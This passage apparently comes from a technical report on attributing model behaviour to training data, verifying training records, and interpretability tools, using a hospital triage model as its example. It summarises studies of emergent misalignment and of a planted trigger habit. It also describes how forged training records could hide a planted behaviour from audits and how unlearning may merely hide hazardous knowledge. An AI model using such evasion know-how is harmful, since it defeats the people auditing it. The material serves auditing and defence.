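Tracing a behaviour to pre-training is harder still, because most developers don't publish the data and nobody can retrain a large model to test each suspicion. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried an indirect method for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They used a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate patterns, and identified patterns that made four open models misbehave when strengthened.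 Then they ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated these patterns.

The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Vetter and colleagues describe the link between these texts and the models' bad characters as correlational, and don't claim that the models learned the characters from them. The documents came from a public collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data, so nobody knows whether the models were trained on them. A document can also activate a pattern without having helped to create it, just as a new note about chest pain would activate the hospital model's representation of chest pain.

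They also tested whether the documents could cause the behaviour. Fine-tuning on edited versions of the human-written texts mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, in a model that answered incoherently 32 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents raised the rate to as much as 10.4 per cent, and the model stayed mostly coherent. Questions and answers based on random documents led to a rate of 4.0 per cent in the same model.

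The comparison with random documents is good evidence that the subject matter contributes to misalignment once another model has turned it into questions and answers. It provides little evidence about where the patterns originally came from, because adding documents to a finished model is a different experiment from leaving them out of pre-training. The poor result with human-written texts doesn't rule those texts out as a source either, since plain web text may be the wrong format for a model that has already learned to answer questions.

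### Training by reward

In training by reward, the model writes its own training examples, and an analyst may want to know which of those responses taught it a bad habit. Nautiyal tested whether attribution methods can identify them, using BehaviorTrace, a set of tools and controls for judging such methods. The model was a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights, and the planted habit was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten demonstrations first introduced the habit. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reward training, some of the responses that contained "QZXBT" earned a bonus. An attribution method should pick out the responses that earned it.

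About 9 per cent of a random selection would be correct. Three gradient methods, including TracIn and a simplified TRAK, were right about 38 to 42 per cent of the time. Nautiyal also ranked the responses by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour. This control reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and with two of the three random seeds it matched or beat the best of the three methods.

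For each prompt, the model writes four responses, and the update depends on how their rewards differ. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps with a bonus had large gradients. The methods had therefore mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something. Within those steps, they did no better than chance, but they had little opportunity to do better because Nautiyal had recorded only one gradient for all the responses in a step.

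A second analysis computed a separate gradient for each response. It used fresh responses from a saved checkpoint because the originals weren't in the training logs, and it allowed for the model being most likely to write the responses that had the habit. A method's score was how often it ranked a response with the habit above one without it, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Comparing the direction of the gradients scored 49, 62 and 63 per cent for the three seeds. When Nautiyal sampled new responses from the second model, the score fell from 62 to 53 per cent, which is not clearly better than guessing.

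The habit did have a cause that an analyst could have found. In earlier runs with nearly the same set-up, Nautiyal removed the rewarded responses and trained again, and the habit became 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Removing the same number of other responses changed nothing. One researcher did this work, using a small model and a nonsense word, and it didn't include the activation-based methods. Still, the control for gradient size takes almost no extra work, and a claim to have traced a behaviour with gradients is hard to believe without it.

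### From candidates to causes

A ranking of training examples lists candidate causes of a behaviour. To show that the examples caused it, an analyst has to change the data, retrain the model and see the behaviour change. The analyst also needs to make an equally large random change for comparison, and to repeat both with several seeds. Nautiyal's three models, trained with identical settings, gave the planted answer to 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the test prompts. With single runs, a difference that large could be mistaken for the effect of removing data.

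A failed removal is harder to interpret. If the hospital's analyst removes the 500 top-ranked notes and the model still labels short notes "urgent", those 500 may not have caused the habit, or the other 19,500 may be enough to produce it without them. She can learn more by removing notes that fit a suspected pattern. For instance, she could ask the supplier to leave out every very short note labelled "urgent" in one run, and the same number of random notes in a comparison run. If the habit disappears only in the first run, the short urgent notes caused it as a group, whatever their individual scores.

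This test is practical for 20,000 notes if the supplier's record of them is complete. If the habit survives, the next possible source is pre-training, where a single repeat run can cost more than the hospital could ever spend. Researchers can run such tests on much smaller models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports training 270 models of 67 million weights each, with different groups of sentences removed from the training data. The paper cites earlier work which found that the same data tend to affect small and large models in related ways, so the method may carry over to larger models. However, a result from a small model is still only a possible explanation for a particular large model's habit.

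## Following a training run and verifying its record

Removal experiments compare finished models, but researchers can also follow a single training run through its checkpoints to see when a habit appears and what else changes at about the same time. If the hospital's supplier had kept checkpoints, an analyst could find out whether the triage model already relied on short notes before fine-tuning, but she would first need to know that the checkpoints were genuine.

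### Leftovers from early training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who look only at a finished model can mistake a leftover structure for one the model still uses. She calls this habit "interpretability creationism" because it treats a model as if it had no history. She compares such leftovers to the human tailbone, since they may have been useful early in training and later lost their function. Language models at first behave much like simple tables of which words tend to follow which, and they learn grammar later, so a structure from the early stage could survive without doing anything.

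Saphra thinks it can be misleading to test a structure by switching it off in the finished model and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Switching it off puts the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the network may go wrong for that reason alone. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she imagines a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may be important for French, or it may just interact strongly with many other parts of the network.

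She also describes an experiment that intervened during training. Image classifiers often develop neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from forming, the classifiers performed better, so a network doesn't need them to classify well, even though they look essential. The experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary network that has already developed such neurons relies on them.

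Saphra's group watched a structure emerge in a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words. Immediately after the structure developed, the model improved quickly at some difficult points of grammar. One would expect this order if the improvement depended on the structure, but some other change could have produced both. Saphra accepts that observation alone can't settle such questions: "Causal claims require interventions!"

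Checkpoints can still rule out a wrong explanation. Her group trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the finished models fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar text differently. The worse cluster might have contained only slow runs that would have joined the better one with more training. The checkpoints showed instead that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it over time, although some other models moved to the better one. This would matter to a hospital because longer training can fix a model that is merely slow, but not one that is stuck in the worse cluster.

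### The order in which structures appear

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed a language model with 3 million weights through 50,000 training steps. The model has two layers, each with eight attention heads, which select the earlier positions to draw information from. At four checkpoints, they measured how much each head helps or hinders the prediction of particular tokens, a measure they call susceptibility.

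In simplified terms, the researchers make many small random changes to a head's weights, and changes that do a lot of damage are rare. For each change they record how much the average loss rises, and how the loss on one particular token moves relative to that average. The susceptibility is

$$\chi = -\,\text{Cov}\big(L(w)-L(w^*),\;\ell(w)-L(w)\big)$$

where $w^*$ stands for the trained weights, $w$ for the changed ones, $L$ for the average loss and $\ell$ for the loss on the chosen token. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

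Suppose three equally likely changes to a head raise the average loss by 0, 1 and 2 units. The loss on the chosen token, the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", changes by 0, 2 and 4 units relative to the average. The covariance between these two sets of changes is 1.33, and the susceptibility is −1.33. Damage to the head worsens this prediction more than most, so the head supports it. If the loss on "cat" had changed by 0, −2 and −4 units relative to the average, the susceptibility would be +1.33. Damage would then make "cat" more likely, which would mean the head suppresses it.

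With 16 heads, every token gets a list of 16 susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues plotted the tokens so that those with similar lists lay close together.

| Training step | What the plot showed |
|---|---|
| 900 | Different kinds of token were mostly mixed together |
| 9,000 | A cluster of spaces and line breaks had split off |
| 17,500 | Repeated sequences, like the second "the cat", had separated from other kinds of token |
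| 49,900 | The spaces had rejoined the rest, arranged roughly by how many spaces came before them |

The separation of repeated sequences coincided with the growth of the induction circuit, which researchers already knew about. Some heads in this circuit record which token came before each position, and others use that information to continue a sequence as it continued earlier in the text. Previous studies of the same model used other measures and found the circuit developing in the same period, which is some evidence that susceptibilities detect real structure.

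The arrangement of the spaces was a new finding. Wang and colleagues think the model has learned to count them, possibly with many heads at once, but they can't yet explain how. They didn't suppress this structure during training, so the study can't show whether the model needs it.

The researchers repeated the work on three more models with different starting weights and a different batch order. The same kinds of token ended up in similar parts of the plot, and the structures developed in similar ways, but the heads that did particular jobs, such as induction, differed between models. If this also holds for large models, an analyst's findings about the general organisation of the triage model might still apply after retraining, although she would have to find the individual parts again. The evidence so far comes from a tiny model with a simplified design, and the prominence of spaces probably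 depends on how its text was split into tokens.

### Which data moved the weights

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, asked which texts move a model towards its final weights at each stage of training. They define the contribution of a batch as the amount by which it reduces the squared distance to the end of the run:

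$$\text{Contribution} = \lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the final weights, and $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ for the weights before and after the batch.

In the two-weight triage model, the order A, B, C took the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1.5, 0.5). The squared distance to the end fell from 2.5 to 0.5 and then to 0. Phase A accounted for 80 per cent of that reduction, yet the finished model gives the wrong score for phase A's note. Later training can overwrite what a text taught even when that text moved the weights most of the way, so a large contribution doesn't mean that the text explains the model's behaviour.

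Nishida and colleagues applied an approximate version to 18 Pythia language models, including some repeated runs from the seed experiments, with 154 checkpoints for each. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, while texts about science and computing contributed relatively more later. Near the end, 8 to 10 per cent of the sampled texts moved the weights away from their final position. The broad pattern was similar across seeds, but its timing varied with model size, and the two smallest models didn't show the same late shift.

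The ranking of texts depends heavily on where the run stops. Treating step 30,000 as the end instead of step 143,000 produced a ranking whose average correlation with the original was −0.55. The approximation is also least accurate early in training. In the smallest model, its correlation with the exact values was about 0.6 early on and 0.95 late.

One run with 410 million weights behaved quite differently from the others. Van der Wal and colleagues had already reported it among the failed runs with a spike in the loss. The measure can therefore separate a failed run from ordinary variation between seeds, but a plot of the loss would have exposed this one too. A more useful test for safety would be a run in which the model learned a bad habit despite normal loss and test scores, but the study didn't include one.

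### What a record must contain

Even in this unusually open collection, Nishida and colleagues had to leave out one seed because the released files lacked the record of its data order. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey, explain why weights and data alone are not enough to repeat a run. Many optimisers base each step on a running average of past gradients as well as the current one. If the average keeps a share $\beta$ of its old value at every step, the influence of a past gradient halves after

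$$h=\frac{\log 0.5}{\log\beta}$$

steps. That is about 7 steps for $\beta = 0.9$, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. An auditor who restarted training from the right weights, but without these averages, would get different results from a perfectly honest supplier.

The survey's checklist for repeating an experiment runs to a dozen categories. For checking a language model, the most important contents are:

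- the data and the exact order in which the model saw the examples, including how they were grouped into batches
- the full state at each checkpoint, with the optimiser's averages as well as the weights
- the random seeds for the starting weights, the data order and any random alterations to the data
- the schedule of step sizes, and whether the developer kept or reset the optimiser's averages between pre-training and fine-tuning
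- the code, the software versions and the hardware

For training by reward, the record would also need the responses that the model wrote and the rewards they earned.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis wrote for researchers who want to repeat one another's experiments, so their checklist relies on honest record-keeping. A dishonest supplier could falsify every entry.

### Re-running part of the record

An auditor could repeat the whole run, but for a large model this would cost as much as training it did. Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper check in 2021, called proof-of-learning. The supplier provides a series of checkpoints, and according to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) each comes with a list of the data that led to it and extra information such as the optimiser's state. The auditor then re-runs selected stretches of training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, developed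 a version that works as follows:

1. The supplier divides the run into segments of 50 steps and saves the full state at the start of each segment and the weights at its end.
2. After each pass through the data, the supplier publishes a hash of these files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file.
3. Only then does the auditor choose segments at random, so the supplier can't prepare those segments specially.
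4. The supplier hands over the files for the chosen segments, and the auditor checks them against the hash.
5. The auditor loads each starting state, repeats the 50 steps on the listed data and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

The comparison divides the mismatch by the distance that the weights moved in the re-run:

$$e=\frac{\lVert\hat w-w_{\text{end}}\rVert}{\lVert\hat w-w_{\text{start}}\rVert}$$

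where $\hat w$ stands for the weights after the re-run. If a supplier falsely claims that phase B took the two-weight model from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the re-run ends at (1.5, 0.5) instead. That point is as far from the claimed end as from the start, so $e$ is 1 and the auditor rejects the record.

If a supplier invents a share $s$ of the segments and the auditor checks $k$ of them, the probability that the false record goes undetected is at most $(1-s)^k$. If a tenth of the segments are invented and the auditor checks ten, this upper limit is 35 per cent. The auditor needs 29 checks to bring it below 5 per cent. A supplier who tampers with only one segment, for example to plant a hidden behaviour, will usually go undetected. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, ten checks would have had only a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of including the altered segment.

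Looking for oddities in a training log is no substitute for these checks. Nguyen and colleagues forged runs by copying statistics from real training and adding a little noise. Given the logs, each of three automatic detectors rated a forged run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Hardware noise and forged records

Graphics processors, the chips developers use for training, don't always carry out arithmetic identically, so the same training steps can produce slightly different weights. An exact match would be too strict a test. Nguyen and colleagues re-ran segments of the auditor's own training and set the tolerance at ten times the largest mismatch they found. For image classifiers, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a recorded end point could be wrong by most of the distance the weights had moved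 and still pass. One forged run passed when the auditor happened to draw a segment that was only partly genuine, with a mismatch of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65.

Deliberate forgery is a more serious problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that an adversary can construct records that pass proof-of-learning using fewer resources than honest training. They didn't test their own scheme against such forgers, and it doesn't yet check that the segments join into one continuous run ending in the delivered model. If the auditor reveals the choices after each pass, a supplier may also learn that no checks remain and invent the rest of the run.

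The system rejected every run with corrupted labels or deliberately altered gradients, and wrongly rejected at most 4.4 per cent of honest runs. But it accepted 31 to 47 per cent of runs in which a tenth of the training was invented. The largest network tested had about 500,000 weights. Repeating the chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the full procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mainly because the auditor also trained a model for comparison.

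### Tying the data to the starting weights

A forger can also invent a training run that would produce the delivered weights. The supplier of the two-weight model could hide phases A and B by claiming to have trained from (0, 0) on the single example (3, 1) with target 5, which also leads to (1.5, 0.5). Re-running this false history would produce the same weights, so it would pass the check.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a protocol to prevent this, called proof-of-training-data. The supplier must hash every training example, combine the hashes with a number of its own choosing, and hash the result to get the random seed for the run. That seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the data produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order. In the two-weight model,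 swapping in the false example would change the starting weights, and from almost any other starting weights, training on that example doesn't lead to (1.5, 0.5).

After training, the supplier hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints. The auditor recalculates the seed and checks the start and the order. She can then use a cheap test based on memory. Choi and colleagues found that language models do unusually well on text they have just trained on, and that this advantage gradually fades. They measured it as

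$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen text}-\text{loss on } d$$

where $d$ is a training example and $W$ a checkpoint. If the record is true, $M$ should on average be highest at the checkpoint straight after the model trained on that part of the data.

The researchers tested this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The test detected fake checkpoints made by interpolating linearly between two real ones, and a record that joined two separate runs. It needed about 1 per cent of the data, and the new tests together used an estimated 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

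Undeclared data are harder to detect, because an auditor can't measure a model's memory of texts she has never seen. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 per cent of computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and re-running that segment confirmed the problem. But a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, as would small direct edits to the weights. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning (training by reward), because the supplier can't hash the data before the model has generated them. The researchers call their tools heuristic and don't claim to have proved them secure.

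### Checking without seeing the data

These checks require the auditor to handle the supplier's weights and training data, which may include patients' notes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that the supplier give the auditor only hashes, and that the checks run on neutral computers that both sides trust.

Cryptographers are working on an alternative called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes one for fine-tuning. The supplier commits to the data and the starting state, proves that each training step followed the rules, and combines the proofs into a single short one. To limit the work, the method covers only a small set of trainable weights, such as a LoRA add-on. That could suit the hospital's fine-tuning but not the pre-training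 of the base model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype proofs of training.

### From a genuine record to a cause

A verified record would show what happened in training, within the limits of the checks, but not why the model gives a particular judgment. For the two-weight model, the record is also an explanation, because anyone can work through the phases and see why chest pain alone scores 1.5. The record of the triage model's training could be just as complete, but nobody could follow billions of weights through every step to see why the model gave the man with the aching jaw the label it did.

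The record also leaves out some facts about the data. A hash can identify the 20,000 bed schedules the supplier used, but it can't prove which model wrote them. If the supplier started from another company's base model, its record won't cover that model's pre-training.

The record is most useful as a starting point for experiments. An analyst could start the removal test for the short urgent notes from a genuine checkpoint, without repeating the earlier training. Without a verified record, she might remove notes that the supplier never used.

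## Tools for reading a finished model and what each can establish

Most hospitals will never see a training record. An analyst who has only the finished triage model can still run notes through it and record and change its activations. Researchers have built many tools to do this, nearly all of them for studying mechanism, meaning what the finished model computes between the note and the label. Some can show only that a piece of information is present inside the model, while others can show that the label depends on it.

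### Probes

A probe reads one property from the activations $h$ with a weighted sum:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the note mentions chest pain. The analyst fits $w$ and $b$ to notes she has already marked. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview for lay readers, describes an even simpler method, in which a researcher averages the activations over many texts about cats and treats the average as the direction for cats.

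Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 1 if the note mentions chest pain, and the second is 1 if the note is short. The rest of the model computes the urgency score as 0 times the first plus 2 times the second. A probe can read chest pain perfectly from this layer, yet chest pain has no effect on the label. The probe's success establishes only that a weighted sum can recover chest pain from this layer, on notes like the ones the analyst tested. That is unsurprising when the note contains the words "chest pain". A probe is more informative when it detects something the note doesn't state, such as whether the nurse was worried. The analyst should then check that the probe beats a classifier that sees only the words.

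A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. If the two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for notes with chest pain, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for the rest, no weighted sum of the activations separates the groups, but their product does.

### Lenses

A language model chooses its next word by multiplying the final layer's state by a table $W_U$ with a row for every token, which gives each token a score called a logit. The logit lens applies the same table to the state $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer and skips everything in between. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, first allows for what the later layers usually do to that state:

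$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\,h_\ell \qquad\qquad \text{Jacobian lens: } W_U\,J_\ell\,h_\ell$$

The table $J_\ell$ records how much a slight change in each number in layer $\ell$ changes each number in the final state, averaged over many texts.

Suppose the score for "urgent" is the first number of the final state and the score for "routine" is the second. If a middle layer's state is (0, 3), the logit lens gives "urgent" a score of 0 and "routine" a score of 3. But if the later layers swap the two numbers, the model will answer "urgent", and the Jacobian lens correctly gives "urgent" the higher score.

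The logit lens works best if directions keep their meaning from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved the outputs of single neurons to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This is mildly reassuring, although several earlier studies they cite suggested that representations change between layers.

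In the triage model, a lens might list "cardiac", "heart" and "urgent" halfway through the network. The analyst could conclude that the state at that point favours those words. Later layers could still cancel them, and the list doesn't show which part of the note put them there. Single tokens also describe medical concepts poorly, since "heart attack" takes at least two. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by deriving a direction for a whole phrase and comparing it with the activation.

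### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the analyst must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to propose the candidates. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$h\approx\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i \qquad\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i$, which can't be negative, is how much of that direction the activation contains. The second term of the loss penalizes every entry used, so most of the $f_i$ end up at zero. Researchers call the entries features and label each one by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. Tools of this kind produced the combinations of neurons that Amodei describes and the patterns that Vetter and colleagues matched to web documents.

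The penalty for using entries can distort the result. Suppose the triage model represents chest pain as the direction (1, 0) and short notes as (0, 1). A short note about chest pain then gives (1, 1). The autoencoder can rebuild this exactly from the two separate entries, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or from a single diagonal entry, with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. If worried nurses often type short notes about chest pain, training tends to add the diagonal entry, and the analyst finds a feature for "hurried chest-pain note" in a model that handles the two properties separately.

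The labels can also mislead. According to the same lay overview, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all. Experiments on networks with random weights indicate that the usual summary scores often can't establish whether an autoencoder has found anything the network learned. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on the field, notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models.

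Finding a feature for short notes in the triage model would still be useful, particularly if nobody had suspected that length mattered. Researchers could then examine the feature with the next kind of test.

### Steering and ablation

To find out whether the model uses a pattern, an analyst has to change the pattern and watch the output. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, steering adds some amount $\alpha$ of it to the activations, and ablation removes whatever amount is there:

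$$\text{steering: } h+\alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

She might take a long note about a heart attack that the model labels "routine", add the direction for short notes and see the label change to "urgent". Then she could remove the direction from a short note about a sprained wrist and see "urgent" change to "routine". If random directions of the same size have no effect, as in Nadaf's experiments on harmful personas, she has good evidence that this direction affects the label on the notes she tried.

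Successful steering alone doesn't show how the model normally produces a label. Adding the direction that raises the score of the word "urgent" would also change the label, without explaining why the model normally chooses that word. The analyst also needs evidence that the direction carries note length in ordinary use, which she can look for with probes and features, and that removing it changes the label.

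Ablation can miss a real cause. If the model stores note length in two places and later layers use whichever value is larger, removing either one alone changes nothing. The same problem arose with the two identical training notes, where only removing both made a difference.

It can also create a false cause, as Saphra warned. If an activation normally lies between 4 and 6, setting it to its average of 5 disturbs the model less than setting it to 0, a value it never takes. In activation patching, analysts instead copy the value from a run on a matched note, such as the same case written out at length. Each copied value is one the model does produce, although the combination of values may be new.

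### Circuit tracing

Steering and ablation test one suspected cause at a time. Circuit tracing proposes a whole route from the input to one particular output. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an introduction to the method, explains it through replacement models and attribution graphs, which fit together roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original network but uses sparse features instead of neurons.
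2. They run one note through it and record which features become active.
3. For each pair of connected features, they multiply the activity of the earlier one by the strength of its connection to the later one. The product is the earlier feature's contribution.
4. They drop the small contributions, which leaves a graph that runs from the words of the note to the label.
5. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

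For the man with the aching jaw, suppose three features feed the feature that raises "urgent". "Jaw pain" has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5, so it contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. "Nausea" contributes 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and "short note" contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The total is 3.8, and 63 per cent of it comes from the length of the note. An analyst could then state a specific mechanism, which she could not do with any of the earlier tools.

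However, the graph describes the replacement, not the original network. If the original network's activity at that point corresponds to a total of 5.0, the replacement has missed 1.2, and the missing part could be a sensible medical route that the graph doesn't contain. Researchers also usually copy the attention pattern from the real run, so the graph can't show why the model attended to "jaw". Because the graph covers only one note, it remains a hypothesis about this patient's label until step 5 succeeds on a range of notes. Another analyst might also have drawn a different graph.

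### Model diffing

None of these tools can show whether the triage model acquired its reliance on short notes in pre-training or in fine-tuning. Model diffing can, because it compares a model with its own ancestor. The analyst gives both models the same note $x$ and subtracts:

$$\delta(x)=h_{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Subtracting the base model from the fine-tuned model works neuron by neuron because fine-tuning started from the base model's weights, so unit 412 in one normally corresponds to unit 412 in the other. The subtraction would be meaningless for two models from separate training runs, because neurons can be renumbered without changing what a network computes, and the same number need not refer to corresponding neurons.

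If unit 412 averages 0.2 on short notes in the base model and 1.5 in the triage model, and stays at 0.1 on long notes in both, fine-tuning made it respond to shortness. If it was already at 1.5 on short notes in the base model, the response came from pre-training. Either way, the analyst would need ablation to show that the unit affects the label, and retraining to identify which notes caused the response. If the supplier fine-tuned first on demonstrations and then by reward, the analyst would also need the checkpoint between the two stages to tell which one caused the change.

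Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with their base versions in this way. Some of the models had emergent misalignment, some had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, and some had backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pre-training. A large change in behaviour may therefore appear in a diff as an existing function that switches on in new situations, and an analyst who searches only for new structures would miss it.

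They also examined models that had undergone "unlearning" to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A hospital whose supplier claims to have trained away the reliance on short notes could ask for the same comparison. If the unit still responds to length as strongly as before but no longer affects the label, later fine-tuning might restore the reliance.

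### Tools that answer in plain language

All of these methods produce numbers, directions or lists of words that the analyst must interpret. Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) names activation oracles and natural language autoencoders as representative methods.

An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's input as artificial tokens and add a question. They train the oracle on cases where they know the answer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) explains that in tests of such tools, the tool receives the activation and the question but not the original text. An analyst could give the oracle an activation from the triage model and ask, "Is this note short?" or "Was the writer worried?"

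An oracle is a probe that takes questions in English, and it has the same limitation. A correct answer shows that the information is recoverable, but not that the triage model uses it. The oracle's answers can also include guesses. If the activation clearly encodes jaw pain and nausea, an oracle may add that the patient is a man over 50 because such patients often are. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* reports that tools trained on questions and answers invented patients' names when describing activations from clinical summaries. A new training method made this much rarer but did not eliminate it.

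A useful check is to keep the question the same and swap in an activation from a different note. If the answer stays the same, it didn't come from the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses a version of this check, holding the candidate phrases fixed while changing the model's internal state.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions with known answers. Their method trains two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Researchers reward the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original. One simple measure of the resemblance is

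$$R=1-\frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. A value of 1 means a perfect match.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the reconstructor as a copy of the original model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned formula converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Training was unstable when both parts began as exact copies of the original model, so the developers first trained them on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text that preceded each one.

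Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training, even though the reward depended only on reconstruction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same tool to a change in training by describing the difference between two models' activations rather than one model's activations.

### Why a good reconstruction can carry a false description

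The reward depends on whether the reconstructor can recover the activation from the verbaliser's words, and false words can work as well as true ones. Suppose the triage model's activation is (1, 0) for every short note and (0, 1) for every long one. The verbaliser writes "the nurse suspects a heart attack" for the first and "the nurse is calm" for the second. The reconstructor learns which activation each sentence stands for and scores a perfect 1 every time, even though the activations encode only the note's length, not the nurse's state of mind.

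Starting from ordinary summaries makes an arbitrary code less likely, because the words begin with their usual meanings. But a summary of a note is often enough to make a good guess at the model's state after reading that note, so a description can score well by repeating the patient's symptoms. That doesn't help an analyst who already knows the symptoms and wants to know what the model did with them.

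A description can also score high while missing or misstating a small but important part of the activation. Take an activation of (3, 1, 0.2), whose squared length is 9 + 1 + 0.04 = 10.04. If the description captures the first two numbers but gives the reconstructor no information about the third, the error is 0.04 and $R$ is 0.996. A false statement about the third number could lower $R$ only slightly more. But if later layers multiply the third number by 50, it alone may determine the label.

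A description is therefore best treated as a lead to test. If it includes "the note is short and hurried", the analyst can have the reconstructor rebuild the activation with and without that phrase, then add the difference between the two results to the triage model's activations. If the label changes as expected, and the same test with an irrelevant phrase has no such effect, she has evidence from an intervention, which the wording alone could not provide.

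Researchers have also trained models to explain their own computations. At the hospital, the supplier would delete single phrases from thousands of notes, record whether each deletion changed the label, and then train the model to predict these results. The model's answers would describe which phrases affect the label, and anyone could check a sample by making the deletions. But the quality of the answers is limited by the range of experiments used in training, and the extra training may alter the model that the hospital wanted to understand. A model is also not necessarily the best tool for interpreting itself. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a decoder with 4 billion weights described the activations of larger models better than decoders built from those larger models did.

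### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers built many of these tools because they believed that single neurons were unreadable. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped establish that belief, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He claims, in what he calls a working hypothesis, that the field misread its main evidence for superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

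His figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "neuron poles" and estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

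The famous counterexample was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that it responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

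He proposes that other apparent mixtures arise through recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect further, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination arbitrary. Knowing the training history makes the mechanism easier to understand, as Saphra had argued it should.

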